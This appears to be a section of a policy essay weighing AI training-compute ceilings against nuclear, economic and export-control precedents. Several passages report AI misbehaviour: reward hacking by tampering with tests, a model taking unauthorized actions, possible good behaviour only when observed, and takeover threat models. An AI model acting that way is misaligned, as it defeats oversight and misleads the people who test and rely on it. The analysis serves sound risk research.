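If each training run has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 200 independent runs is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18 percent. The 0.1 percent is only an assumption. Even 300 models without a catastrophe could not confirm it, since the rule of three would put the upper bound on the chance per model at about 1 percent.

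The number of runs is easier to estimate. Kumar and Manning made their forecast in April 2025 by projecting the computing power available for AI, assuming that 30 to 40 percent would go to training released models, and dividing that share among models of different sizes in roughly the proportions of earlier years. Their 90 percent ranges contained all the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, but this is a fairly weak test because they had fitted the method to data from those years. The table combines their forecasts with the assumed risk of 0.1 percent per model.

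| Training compute above | Models by the end of 2028: median and 90 percent range | Chance of at least one catastrophe, using the median | Risk per model that would keep the total at 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 165 (103 to 306) | 15 percent | 1 in 16,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 81 (45 to 148) | 8 percent | 1 in 8,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 27 (9 to 56) | 3 percent | 1 in 2,700 |
| 10^28 FLOP | 3 (0 to 8) | 0.3 percent | 1 in 300 |

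For models above 10^25 FLOP, the forecast's range gives a total risk of 10 to 26 percent. The percentages decrease down the table only because there are fewer large models. A larger model is probably more dangerous than a smaller one trained the same way.

Kumar and Manning counted notable released models. Developers also train models they keep private or abandon, so the true number of runs is higher. But Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP suggests there may be fewer models above that threshold than outsiders thought.

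A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would rule out about half of the 165 models but allow the rest, plus any replacements that developers trained just below the ceiling. Controlling the total would also require a limit on the number of runs, much as ICRP's dose limits cover all regulated sources together. A regulator could impose such a limit under the treaty by Scher and colleagues by rationing approvals, which the treaty requires for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

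Perhaps only the most advanced models of their time are dangerous. Kumar and Manning expect about 15 new models a year to be within a factor of ten of the largest one so far, and they expect that number to change little from year to year. If each of these models had a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 1.5 percent a year, or 14 percent over a decade.

### Runs that fail together

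All these figures assume that each run is like a separate throw of the dice. But developers use similar methods, so if one model is dangerous, others probably are too. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that present methods are perfectly safe and a 10 percent chance that they carry a risk of 1 percent per run. The average risk per run is still 0.1 percent, but the risk from 200 runs is only about half as high as before:

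0.10 × (1 − 0.99^200) ≈ 0.087, or about 9 percent

A clean record is also more informative in this case. After 100 runs without a catastrophe, the chance that the methods are unsafe falls from 10 percent to about 4 percent. This inference holds only if later runs resemble earlier ones.

Connections between models can also increase the danger. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) distinguishes an AI that could take over the world by itself from a group of AIs that could do so together. The group might coordinate in advance, but it might not need to, since a war could give many systems an opportunity at the same time, or one system's attempt could encourage others to join in. Testing each model separately for safety might then find nothing wrong, and there would be no meaningful risk per run to add up. A compute ceiling might keep any single model from becoming powerful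 enough to take over, but it would do less to stop many weaker models that people had come to depend on.

### Limits on reactor accidents

Nuclear regulation offers a closer precedent for this problem than the dose limit. One of the safety goals the NRC adopted in 1986 is that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of accidental death that people near a plant already face. The existing risk was about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the goal allows an additional 5 in 10 million. Nobody can observe a probability that small, so the NRC also uses targets for earlier stages of an accident. Serious damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large early release of radiation less than once in 100,000.

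The number of reactors matters, just as the number of training runs does. At the target rate, one of the 94 or so reactors in the United States would suffer core damage about once a century, and one of the world's 440 or so about once every 23 years. The actual rate has been higher. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima wrecked five reactor cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or one per 4,000 reactor-years, though the Chernobyl design would never have received an American licence. Three of the five were at Fukushima, where a single tsunami knocked out the cooling, so reactors can fail together too.

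Before engineers could calculate such probabilities, they used a reactor's size as a proxy. In 1950, advisers to the US Atomic Energy Commission proposed that nobody should live within a distance of a reactor proportional to the square root of its power. Under that rule, a modern reactor would have needed about 17 miles. Engineers soon showed that a strong containment building could replace most of that distance. The use of reactor size offers some support for using training compute as a proxy while nothing better exists. But the early rule required more protection for large reactors and never prohibited them, so it resembles a compute threshold more than a ceiling.

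The safety goals tolerate occasional core damage because other barriers should still protect the public. At Three Mile Island the containment held, little radiation escaped, and the NRC then required better training and control rooms. An AI regulator could similarly set a target probability for some event short of catastrophe, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's computers, and learn from near misses. But that probability would be difficult to estimate. Yudkowsky points out that even Chernobyl's designers had a written theory, based on physics, of why their reactor would not explode, and that AI developers understand their models much less well.

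Some regulators require extra caution for accidents that kill many people at once. Dutch guidelines for hazardous plants allow an accident with ten or more deaths once in 100,000 years, but one with a hundred or more only once in 10 million years. The acceptable frequency falls a hundredfold each time deaths rise tenfold. Extending the rule to 8 billion deaths would require a probability below 1 in 10^22 a year. Nobody could demonstrate that for any technology, so the rule works for chemical plants but can't be used to set a limit on extinction risk.

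### The dismal theorem

Economists have met the same difficulty in climate policy. They usually assess a risk by multiplying the probability of each outcome by its harm and adding up the results. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) showed that for some catastrophes this sum grows without limit, and called this result the dismal theorem. Worse disasters are less likely, but if the harm rises faster than the probability falls, the rarer a disaster is, the more it adds to the total.

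For example, suppose the loss of well-being quadruples each time consumption halves, and a disaster that halves consumption has a probability of 1 percent. If each further halving is half as likely as the one before, every step adds twice as much to the expected loss as the previous step, and the sum grows without limit. If each further halving is only an eighth as likely, every step adds half as much, and the sum is finite.

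A distribution has a fat tail when the probability of extreme outcomes falls this slowly. Weitzman argued that ignorance produces fat tails. Even if the true distribution is an ordinary bell curve, scientists must estimate its width from limited data, and the possibility that it is wider than it looks makes extreme outcomes more likely. More data mostly improve estimates of the middle of the curve, because extreme events are too rare to turn up.

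Weitzman avoided an infinite answer by putting a finite value on civilisation. Nobody knows that value, and the recommended sacrifice depends heavily on it. If civilisation is worth 1,000 times annual consumption, then under his formula society should give up 83 percent of its consumption to remove a 1 in 200 chance of a life-ending catastrophe. If it is worth only 100 times annual consumption, the figure falls to 33 percent.

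Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among possible catastrophes, but in 2009 he thought climate change was the most worrying of them. He reasoned that people know roughly how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and that evolution has already tried countless genetic combinations, which makes a disaster from modified crops less plausible. Superhuman AI has no comparable record, so by Weitzman's test it belongs with the risks that people understand least.

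The economist William Nordhaus thought the theorem rested on very strong assumptions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he observes that if losses can be infinite, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small its chance of hitting the Earth. But real societies accept tiny risks when removing them is ruinously expensive. He also looked for evidence of fat tails. Ancient ice suggested an upper bound on how much carbon dioxide could warm the planet, and in economic records from 188 countries, very deep slumps were too rare for the theorem to hold at normal levels of risk aversion.

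Neither check works for AI. No physical record comparable to an ice core can put bounds on what a future model could do, and slumps in individual countries provide little evidence about the chance of a catastrophe that destroys every country at once.

Nordhaus also objects that the theorem doesn't include the effect of any policy, which matters for compute ceilings. If an asteroid is too big to deflect, the harm it would do is no reason to spend money on deflecting it. Similarly, the case for a ceiling depends on how much it would reduce the probability of catastrophe, not only on how bad the catastrophe would be. A ceiling could also create extreme risks. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty opens some paths to authoritarian rule, and Scher considers enforcing it by destroying infrastructure, which could lead to war. In the published version of his reply, *The Economics of Tail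 Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), Nordhaus finds no universal rule for when to trust a comparison of costs and benefits.

Growiec and Prettner (2025) apply this kind of analysis to AI in *The Economics of p(doom)*, asking how much risk of extinction a planner who cares about human welfare would accept in exchange for the very fast growth of a fully automated economy. Extra wealth adds less and less to people's well-being, so the planner would give up a great deal of wealth to reduce the risk and might refuse to develop such AI at all if some risk remained. The conclusion reverses only if well-being can rise without limit as people get richer. Anyone who rejects both that assumption and the dismal theorem's assumption of unlimited losses has to estimate ordinary probabilities.

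### The value of waiting

Another argument for caution does not depend on infinite losses. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness that cannot be restored afterwards. Preserving it keeps the option of developing it later, which has extra value if people may learn in the meantime how much the wilderness is worth. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

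Suppose an AI project is worth 10 if it goes well and costs 100 if it goes badly, and the chance of its going badly is 8 percent. Starting now looks slightly worthwhile:

0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 100 = 1.2

If the government waits five years, the benefit falls to 9, but researchers discover whether the project is safe. The government then proceeds only if it is:

0.92 × 9 = 8.28

Waiting is clearly better, but without the discovery, a project started five years late would be worth only 0.28. The difference of 8 is the quasi-option value, which comes entirely from what people learn.

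Whether a compute ceiling has this value therefore depends on what researchers could learn while it was in force. Supporters hope researchers would learn how to make AI safe. But Yudkowsky also argues that experiments on weak AI may be a poor guide to strong AI, and a ceiling would leave researchers with only weak AI to study. The delay could still be worthwhile if it led to better theory and better tools for seeing how models work, but not if it only postponed the same risk.

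Delay also does irreversible harm, because lifting a ceiling later cannot bring back patients who would have lived if better AI had produced a cure sooner. Weitzman recognised a similar conflict in climate policy, where it may be impossible to reverse the build-up of greenhouse gases or to recover the money spent on preventing it. The argument therefore supports a temporary ceiling, which governments renew only while research is making progress, better than a permanent one.

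### Whether there is only one chance

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, expect a single decisive failure. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, but the ladder explodes and kills everybody if anyone reaches the top rung, and nobody knows which rung that is.

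Yudkowsky's essay explains why experience with weaker AIs might not prepare people for stronger ones. People can safely experiment on an AI only while it is too weak to defeat them. Once it is strong enough, they have to rely on what they learned before, and a clever system may behave differently when it has a real chance to win, just as someone who can be trusted with ten dollars might still steal a billion. Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn from weaker systems but doubts that they will learn enough. NASA knew the relevant physics and had experience with earlier probes, yet it lost the Mars Observer in 1993. The likely cause was fuel vapour that had leaked into the pipes during eleven months of flight, under conditions that tests on Earth could not fully reproduce.

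But other spacecraft have worked the first time. Viking 1 itself landed safely and operated for six years before the faulty update. Yudkowsky's examples show how careful engineers can fail, but they cannot establish how difficult AI will be.

Carlsmith notes that having only one chance is not alarming in itself. Anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water has only one chance to be right that it isn't poisoned, and hardly anyone worries. People have also done difficult things at the first attempt, such as landing on the Moon, by practising in similar but less dangerous situations. Carlsmith therefore thinks the important question is whether people can practise this way with AI, which would be much harder if an AI hid its intentions during tests. Carlsmith would also try to avoid having only one chance, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough that no single AI could take over.

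Anthropic's researchers are among those who hope to correct mistakes in time. Their *Putting up Bumpers* proposes safeguards that would catch an early human-level AI with the wrong goals and let its developers fix it, just as bumpers keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutter. Yudkowsky would cite the Viking update to argue that such safeguards help only while they still work. A review in Lawfare concludes that the book leaves open how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong ones would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system.

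If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a ceiling has to be below the dangerous level, apply everywhere and never be violated, because reducing dangerous runs from 100 to 10 would achieve little if the first one killed everybody. If Anthropic's approach works, a compute threshold that required developers to install and test safeguards might be enough, and would cost much less.

### Slower and more ordinary harms

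Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes another route to disaster, in which AI might do many smaller kinds of damage through manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance and economic disruption. Together these could weaken society until a shock it would once have survived caused an irreversible collapse.

This resembles a tissue reaction to radiation, which appears only after enough cells have failed. A limit on accumulated damage suits such harm, but a ceiling on the largest training run could miss most of it, since thousands of small models might do as much damage as one large one. Regulators would have to pay more attention to how people use AI and how well institutions are coping. They would have something to observe before the collapse, but might not recognise how close it was.

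In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to be more like electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades because businesses and institutions needed time to adapt. They expect accidents and misuse, but also time to respond. They oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because such policies are hard to enforce and concentrate power in organisations whose failure would affect everyone. They would rather make society more resilient, for example by improving computer security, collecting incident reports and protecting whistleblowers.

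In their view, a compute ceiling would sacrifice useful technology and prevent little harm. A threshold could still be worthwhile if it gave governments better information. Their argument is mainly about how quickly people put new abilities to use, so the rapid advance of AI in 2026 does not refute it, though it does leave institutions less time to adapt. Resilience is a good response to harms like the 55 cancers in a million people, and to many of those that worry Kasirzadeh, but it offers little help against a catastrophe with no survivors. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that estimates of such a catastrophe's probability are too unreliable to guide policy. Their objection applies to the 0.1 percent per run used above, and equally to any confident claim that the risk is small enough to ignore.

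## Developers respond to the limit

A cell in a worker's lung reacts to radiation the same way whether the law allows 20 mSv a year or 50. Regulators can therefore estimate the risk per sievert, set a limit, and expect the estimate to hold afterwards. AI developers, however, can change their methods when the law changes. A company limited to 10^24 FLOP will try to build the most capable model it can within that limit, and it may find methods that nobody had much reason to look for while larger training runs were legal.

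Economists know this problem from monetary policy. In the early 1970s the Bank of England had evidence of a fairly stable relation between interest rates and the amount of money people held, and hoped to use it to control the money supply, but the relation soon broke down. Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank, concluded in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when governments rely on them for control. This is Goodhart's law, now better known in the shorter form that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

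In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas gave a general explanation, now known as the Lucas critique. Even accurate figures from an old policy are a poor guide to a new one that gives people reasons to choose differently, because the figures reflect choices made under the old policy. For example, unemployment had tended to be lower when inflation was higher, which suggested that governments could create jobs by tolerating rising prices. But when inflation stayed high in the 1970s, workers and employers came to expect it and allowed for it in wages, and unemployment rose anyway.

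The correlation between training compute and capability also depends on developers' choices. Developers who spent more on pretraining usually bought better data, hired more researchers and did more post-training, so the past correlation overstates the effect of compute alone. A ceiling would limit compute while developers went on increasing the other inputs.

### How much capability returns

A small model can show the size of the effect. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests approximating capability by a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and inference compute, and admits that this is imperfect. The same form works if P is spending on pretraining compute, which the law caps, and X is spending on everything else, including data, research, post-training and computation at use:

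capability = 0.6 × log P + 0.4 × log X

The logarithms are base 10, so increasing both inputs tenfold adds 1 to the score. The weights are illustrative. A developer with $100 million gets the highest score by splitting the money in proportion to the weights, spending $60 million on pretraining and $40 million on the rest.

Suppose the government caps pretraining at $6 million. If the developer changed nothing else, its score would fall by 0.6. But it now has $54 million to spare, and moving that money to the other inputs raises X from 40 to 94:

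0.4 × log (94 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.15

About a quarter of the lost capability returns, which leaves a net loss of 0.45.

A regulator who relied on past data would have expected more than twice the actual loss. Before the cap, a developer with ten times the budget spent ten times as much on both inputs, so the score rose by 1 for every tenfold increase in pretraining. The regulator would therefore have expected a tenfold cut to lower the score by 1. This error is an example of the Lucas critique. Goodhart's law also applies, because a rival with $1 billion would also spend $6 million on pretraining under the cap, yet its model would score 0.41 higher, so the regulator could no longer tell the two models apart by their pretraining compute.

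The next table repeats the calculation for different weights, with the cap always set at a tenth of the compute the developer would otherwise use for pretraining.

| Weight on pretraining | Loss if the developer changes nothing | Share regained with the same budget | Budget needed to regain everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 25 percent | 13 times the original |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 28 percent | 5 times |
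| 0.3 | 0.3 | 33 percent | 1.9 times |

With a fixed budget, the developer regains between a quarter and a third of the loss in every case. The budget increase needed to regain all of it varies far more. If pretraining has a weight of 0.6, the cap is a serious obstacle, but at 0.3 the developer only has to double its budget. Even a cap that the developer can partly work around slows later progress, since at a weight of 0.6 each further tenfold increase in the budget adds about 0.4 to the score instead of 1.

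The formula wrongly treats the inputs as independent. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how pretraining and reinforcement learning interact, using chess because it let them repeat the training many times. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then used reinforcement learning to train them on puzzles, rewarding them only when every move was correct. Over the range they tested, each tenfold increase in compute for reinforcement learning added a roughly fixed amount to the share of puzzles a model solved at the first attempt. Models with more pretraining started with a higher share and gained more from each tenfold increase.

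A pretraining cap would therefore also reduce the gains from reinforcement learning, and a developer would regain less than the formula implies. Reinforcement learning also did little to increase the share of puzzles that the larger models could solve at least once in 16 attempts, and more pretraining often increased it more. On hard puzzles, however, reinforcement learning led the models to make some correct moves that they had almost never chosen before.

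Still, Shen and colleagues found that as the compute budget grew for a chess model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 percent. They saw a similar link between pretraining and later gains in a language model trained on mathematics. The percentages may not apply to leading models, because the chess models used at most 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP in pretraining, less than a ten-thousandth of the lowest proposed ceiling.

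*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the best performance developers of larger models reach after post-training for a given amount of pretraining compute. It finds that this performance rises fairly steadily with compute, which offers some reassurance that a ceiling would still limit capability. But these developers were free to do more pretraining, so the Lucas critique applies to this estimate too.

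Caputo noted in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that developers had begun to shift from pretraining to reasoning even though no ceiling was in place. They therefore know how to use the inputs that a pretraining cap would not restrict.

### Reinforcement learning under a pretraining cap

In December 2026, Kaplan argued that a limit on pretraining alone could fail to contain AI and also make it more dangerous. He was answering Pachocki's proposal to limit pretraining loss, but the argument applies equally to a ceiling that counts only pretraining compute. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's post, he reasoned that laboratories unable to improve their pretrained models would take smaller, cheaper ones and train them with much more reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to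 Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes his warning that this "may be a more dangerous path".

Reinforcement learning trains a model to do whatever earns a high score. If the scoring is flawed, the model can learn to exploit the flaw, and more training strengthens the habit. For example, a model rewarded whenever its program passes a set of tests may learn to tamper with the tests, which earns the same reward as writing a good program. According to 机器之心, Anthropic trains its models in thousands of scored environments, and Kaplan links some recent incidents to faulty ones. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its higher-risk environments for several weeks after three incidents it had disclosed in July.

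Kaplan also published scores from an automated audit of four models that went into post-training at about the same time. A lower score means less misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving the user.

| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The larger pretrained models behaved better, which fits Kaplan's view that such models learn the intended lesson from alignment training more readily. But the comparison covers only four models, and Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may only have been better at behaving well when observed. The comparison also varies the size of the pretrained model, but the claim about a cap is about giving a small model much more reinforcement learning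 than usual. A direct test would vary the amount of reinforcement learning and keep the pretrained model the same.

Better pretraining also carries a risk, because developers monitor many models by reading the reasoning those models write before answering. OpenAI found that as pretraining loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing any reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan accepts this but expects better pretraining to improve the monitors as well, and considers unrestrained reinforcement learning the greater danger. Pachocki's side also treats reinforcement learning as a possible source of danger, since one claimed advantage of pretraining loss is that developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

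Kaplan's firm competes with OpenAI and would be bound by any limit the industry adopted, which is a reason to read the argument with some care, but its logic is sound. Customers do not pay for low pretraining loss, so a developer could make its loss look worse with little harm to its business, while making its finished model look less capable would risk sales. A compute ceiling creates a slightly different temptation. Developers already want to get the same capability from less compute because compute is expensive, and a ceiling gives them another reason.

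### Firms at other thresholds

The best evidence on how firms respond to a numerical limit comes from France. A firm that reached 50 employees there had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff, and follow a costlier procedure for large layoffs. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, examined records of French firms from 1995 to 2007. The number of firms would normally decline smoothly with size, but more than twice as many manufacturing firms had 49 employees as had 50.

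Garicano and colleagues fitted an economic model in which better managers run larger firms, and used the gap above 49 employees to infer how costly the rules were. They found that the rules acted like a 2.3 percent tax on labour, a fairly small burden but enough to make many firms stop growing. They put the total loss at 3.4 percent of national income if wages could not fall freely, and 1.3 percent if they could. However, some of the clustering may not have been real. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) found much less of it in payroll data than in the tax records, and suspected that firms were under-reporting their staff.

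American export controls provide an example closer to AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and again in October 2023, using performance thresholds to decide which chips the rules covered. The 2022 rule applied to chips, such as Nvidia's A100, that exceeded both a threshold for arithmetic speed and a threshold of 600 gigabytes a second for communication with other chips. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which kept the A100's arithmetic speed but communicated at 400 gigabytes a second. It then made the H800, a similarly modified version of the faster H100, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 of these to train DeepSeek-V3.

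In 2023 the government dropped the communication test and relied on arithmetic performance and performance per unit of chip area. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368 on the government's measure of performance. That was about 15 percent of the H100's score and just below 2,400, where licensing rules began for a chip of its kind. But the H20 had more memory than the H100 and could read it faster, which made it well suited to running finished models. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 too.

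Nvidia's redesigns were legal, and they are an example of substitution. The company reduced the specifications the rule measured and kept or improved the others. The 2023 rule still achieved more than the first one, because an H20 is much worse for training than an H800. Regulators got closer to what they wanted by choosing a better measure, but this took them a year, and by then DeepSeek already had its chips.

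Anthropic probably wasn't limiting training compute to stay under California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, although Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than that. 机器之心 reports that many of these models were far below the threshold, whereas French firms stopped at 49 employees. Anthropic has also been asking lawmakers since June 2026 to lower the threshold to 10^25, which a company trying to stay under it would be unlikely to request.

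### Strategic conduct in exposure law

People who cause exposures also respond to limits. Suppose a repair in a nuclear plant involves a total dose of 150 mSv. Three workers would each receive 50 mSv, which exceeds a 20 mSv limit. The operator can comply by hiring ten temporary workers who receive 15 mSv each. This spreads the risk over more people, but under the linear no-threshold (LNT) model the expected number of cancers is the same.

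Volkswagen committed fraud to pass emissions tests. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency revealed that the company had installed software in its diesel cars that detected official tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen had sold about 11 million cars with the software worldwide, and the affair has cost it more than €30 billion. Researchers at West Virginia University had uncovered the problem by measuring cars' exhaust in ordinary driving.

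Chemical companies have often replaced a restricted substance with a close relative. When manufacturers removed bisphenol A (BPA), which can imitate the hormone oestrogen, from many plastics and till receipts, they often used bisphenol S or bisphenol F instead. Rochester and Bolden (2015) reviewed 32 studies of the substitutes. In tests on cells, bisphenol F was on average about as strong an oestrogen as BPA, and bisphenol S about a third as strong. Toxicologists call this kind of replacement "regrettable substitution". In 2024 the European Union banned BPA, along with other bisphenols it classifies as hazardous, in packaging and other materials that touch food.

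A defender of compute ceilings can fairly say that exposure limits have survived these workarounds. Regulators responded by testing cars on the road and restricting related chemicals as a group, and Volkswagen's cheating has not led anyone to propose abolishing emission limits.

### Counting more of the inputs

The equivalent for compute is to count every stage of training. As *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out, the EU AI Act already adds up the compute for pretraining, synthetic data and fine-tuning. In the small model above, suppose the government caps total spending at $10 million instead of pretraining at $6 million. The developer still spends $6 million on pretraining, but only $4 million on the rest, and its score falls by the full 1. The old correlation between spending and capability still holds because the developer cannot shift spending outside the cap.

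In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to limit the compute that AI companies use to improve capabilities. They assume that companies will redescribe their work to avoid the limit, so they try to write a definition that would work anyway. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, but they reject it because companies would then have no spare compute for safety research.

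Even a broad count of compute would miss many activities that need little of it, such as thinking of a better training method, which is why MIRI's treaty would also restrict research. Inference, the computation used to run a trained model, is a larger gap. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing compute thresholds and found that none attaches any duty to inference. A regulator could count it, but much of it happens after release, when customers decide how long a model works on each problem. Existing rules also depend on what developers report, and according to Ansari, none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom has set up an independent technical way to check the figures.

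Substitution is also hard, which supports the case for a ceiling. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues that developers of the most advanced models can't easily cut training compute without losing capability. The small model gives a similar result when pretraining has a high weight, with the developer needing thirteen times its budget to recover fully. The same article suggests setting the threshold lower to allow for gains from post-training. But developers made the known gains while they were also free to do more pretraining, and a ceiling would give them a much stronger reason to look for others. The article also notes that developers might move their data centres to countries with weaker rules, so the cost of complying matters too.

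Dose limits and compute ceilings therefore differ partly in degree. A ban on one chemical, an emissions test and a threshold for chips all give people a reason to improve whatever the rule leaves out, and regulators have coped by widening the rule. A limit on the dose received in the body is different in kind. Volkswagen's software did not make a gram of nitrogen oxides more harmful, and dividing a repair among ten workers does not change the risk per sievert, so regulators who discover such conduct can still use what they already knew about the harm. Under a compute ceiling, developers would work to get more capability from each permitted operation, so the ceiling itself would change the risk at 10^24 FLOP. Toxicologists could test bisphenol S on cells and learn that it was about a third as strong as BPA, but regulators have no similar test for how much danger a developer has restored by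 moving from pretraining to something else.

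## Algorithmic progress changes what a unit of compute buys

Computing costs money, so developers try to get more out of each operation. When researchers find a better model design or a better way to choose training text, the next model reaches the same level of ability with fewer operations. A fixed compute ceiling therefore permits more capable models every year, even if nobody tries to evade it.

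AI researchers describe this with effective compute, which multiplies the operations a developer performs by the efficiency gained since some reference date:

E = C × A(t)

Effective compute is A(t) × C, where C is training compute in FLOP and A(t) is the efficiency of training methods t years after the reference date, when A equals 1. If methods become three times as efficient each year, A is 27 after three years. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP three years after the reference date then has an effective compute of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, so it should be about as capable as a model trained with that much compute at the reference date. A ceiling limits C but not A, so effective compute can keep growing under it.

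Nothing like algorithmic progress changes the risk from a sievert of radiation. ICRP raised its estimate of the cancer risk per sievert in 1990 because it had learned more about that risk, not because radiation had become more dangerous. A worker who received 20 mSv in 1970 ran much the same risk as one who received it in 1990. Further research brings the estimate closer to a fixed value. Even if a regulator knew exactly how dangerous 10^24 FLOP is today, that figure would be wrong by next year because algorithms would have improved.

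The harm from a given exposure can also change over time. Doctors now cure some cancers that used to kill, which slowly reduces the harm from a sievert, though this makes an old limit safer. Fine particles are a closer parallel to compute. As power stations close and engines change, the mixture of particles changes, and the toxicity of a microgram may change with it. But epidemiologists have years to compare the new mixture with new death rates.

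### Measuring the gain

Researchers measure A by comparing an old method with a new one. The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, which the research organisation Forethought explains in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. If the old method needs 3 × 10^22 FLOP to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 10^22, the gain is 3. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* shows the same idea as a curve of capability against compute, which an improvement shifts to the left. This shift makes a ceiling harder to enforce, because an old capability takes less compute, and harder to set, because the largest permitted model becomes more capable.

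In the best-known older estimate, Anson Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given loss was halving about every eight months. That is an efficiency gain of roughly threefold a year, the rate that MIRI's treaty assumes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Ho and other colleagues published in December 2025, used capability scores from many tests instead of loss and estimated a gain of about sixfold a year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold.

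Part of this spread comes from the choice of metric. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. An estimate of A based on pretraining loss would miss whatever produced that improvement.

Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on which models are compared. A comparison can measure how quickly the most efficient developers improve, or how quickly any developer matches a capability after it first appears. Many researchers think Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 owed their abilities more to an unusually large amount of compute than to good methods. When a well-designed model later matches one of them, the apparent gain in efficiency is enormous. Newer models may also have been trained on more material resembling the tests.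 The highest estimates therefore probably overstate how fast the best methods improve.

If a regulator bases a ceiling on the compute used to train an existing model, the ceiling will include whatever compute that developer wasted. A more careful developer can then reach the same capability while staying well below the ceiling.

### How long a margin lasts

Suppose a regulator does know where danger begins and sets the ceiling below it by a factor of m. If efficiency grows g-fold a year, developers use up the margin when g^t equals m, which gives:

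t = ln m ÷ ln g

A tenfold margin would last 2.303 ÷ 1.099, or about 2.1 years, if progress were threefold a year. To preserve the margin, the regulator would have to divide the ceiling by g every year.

MIRI's treaty would exempt up to 16 H100 chips from monitoring, and Scher and colleagues estimate that this many chips could complete a 10^22 FLOP training run in about a week. As the ceiling falls, the exemption has to shrink at the same rate, or prohibited training would become feasible on unmonitored chips.

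| Efficiency gain per year | A tenfold margin lasts | The ceiling falls from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in | The exemption shrinks from 16 chips to one in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 0.7 years |

The third column also shows how long toxicologists' usual 100-fold safety margin would last if applied to compute. For a food additive, that margin protects people as well now as it did in the 1950s.

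The allowance MIRI made for the delay before a treaty takes effect also depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. If progress is threefold a year, a two-year delay requires lowering the ceiling by a factor of 9. At sixfold the factor is 36, and at sixtyfold it is 3,600, which would have put the ceiling far below anything that inspectors could enforce.

A fixed ceiling would still slow AI down, because it removes one of the two sources of growth. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that the compute behind leading models was growing four to five times a year. If efficiency also grows threefold a year, effective compute rises about 13.5-fold. Under a ceiling set at the size of the largest existing model, it would rise only threefold, so a year's worth of growth without the ceiling would take about 2.4 years. That time falls if algorithms improve faster, to 1.8 years with sixfold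 annual progress and 1.4 years with sixtyfold.

### Leading models below 10^26 FLOP

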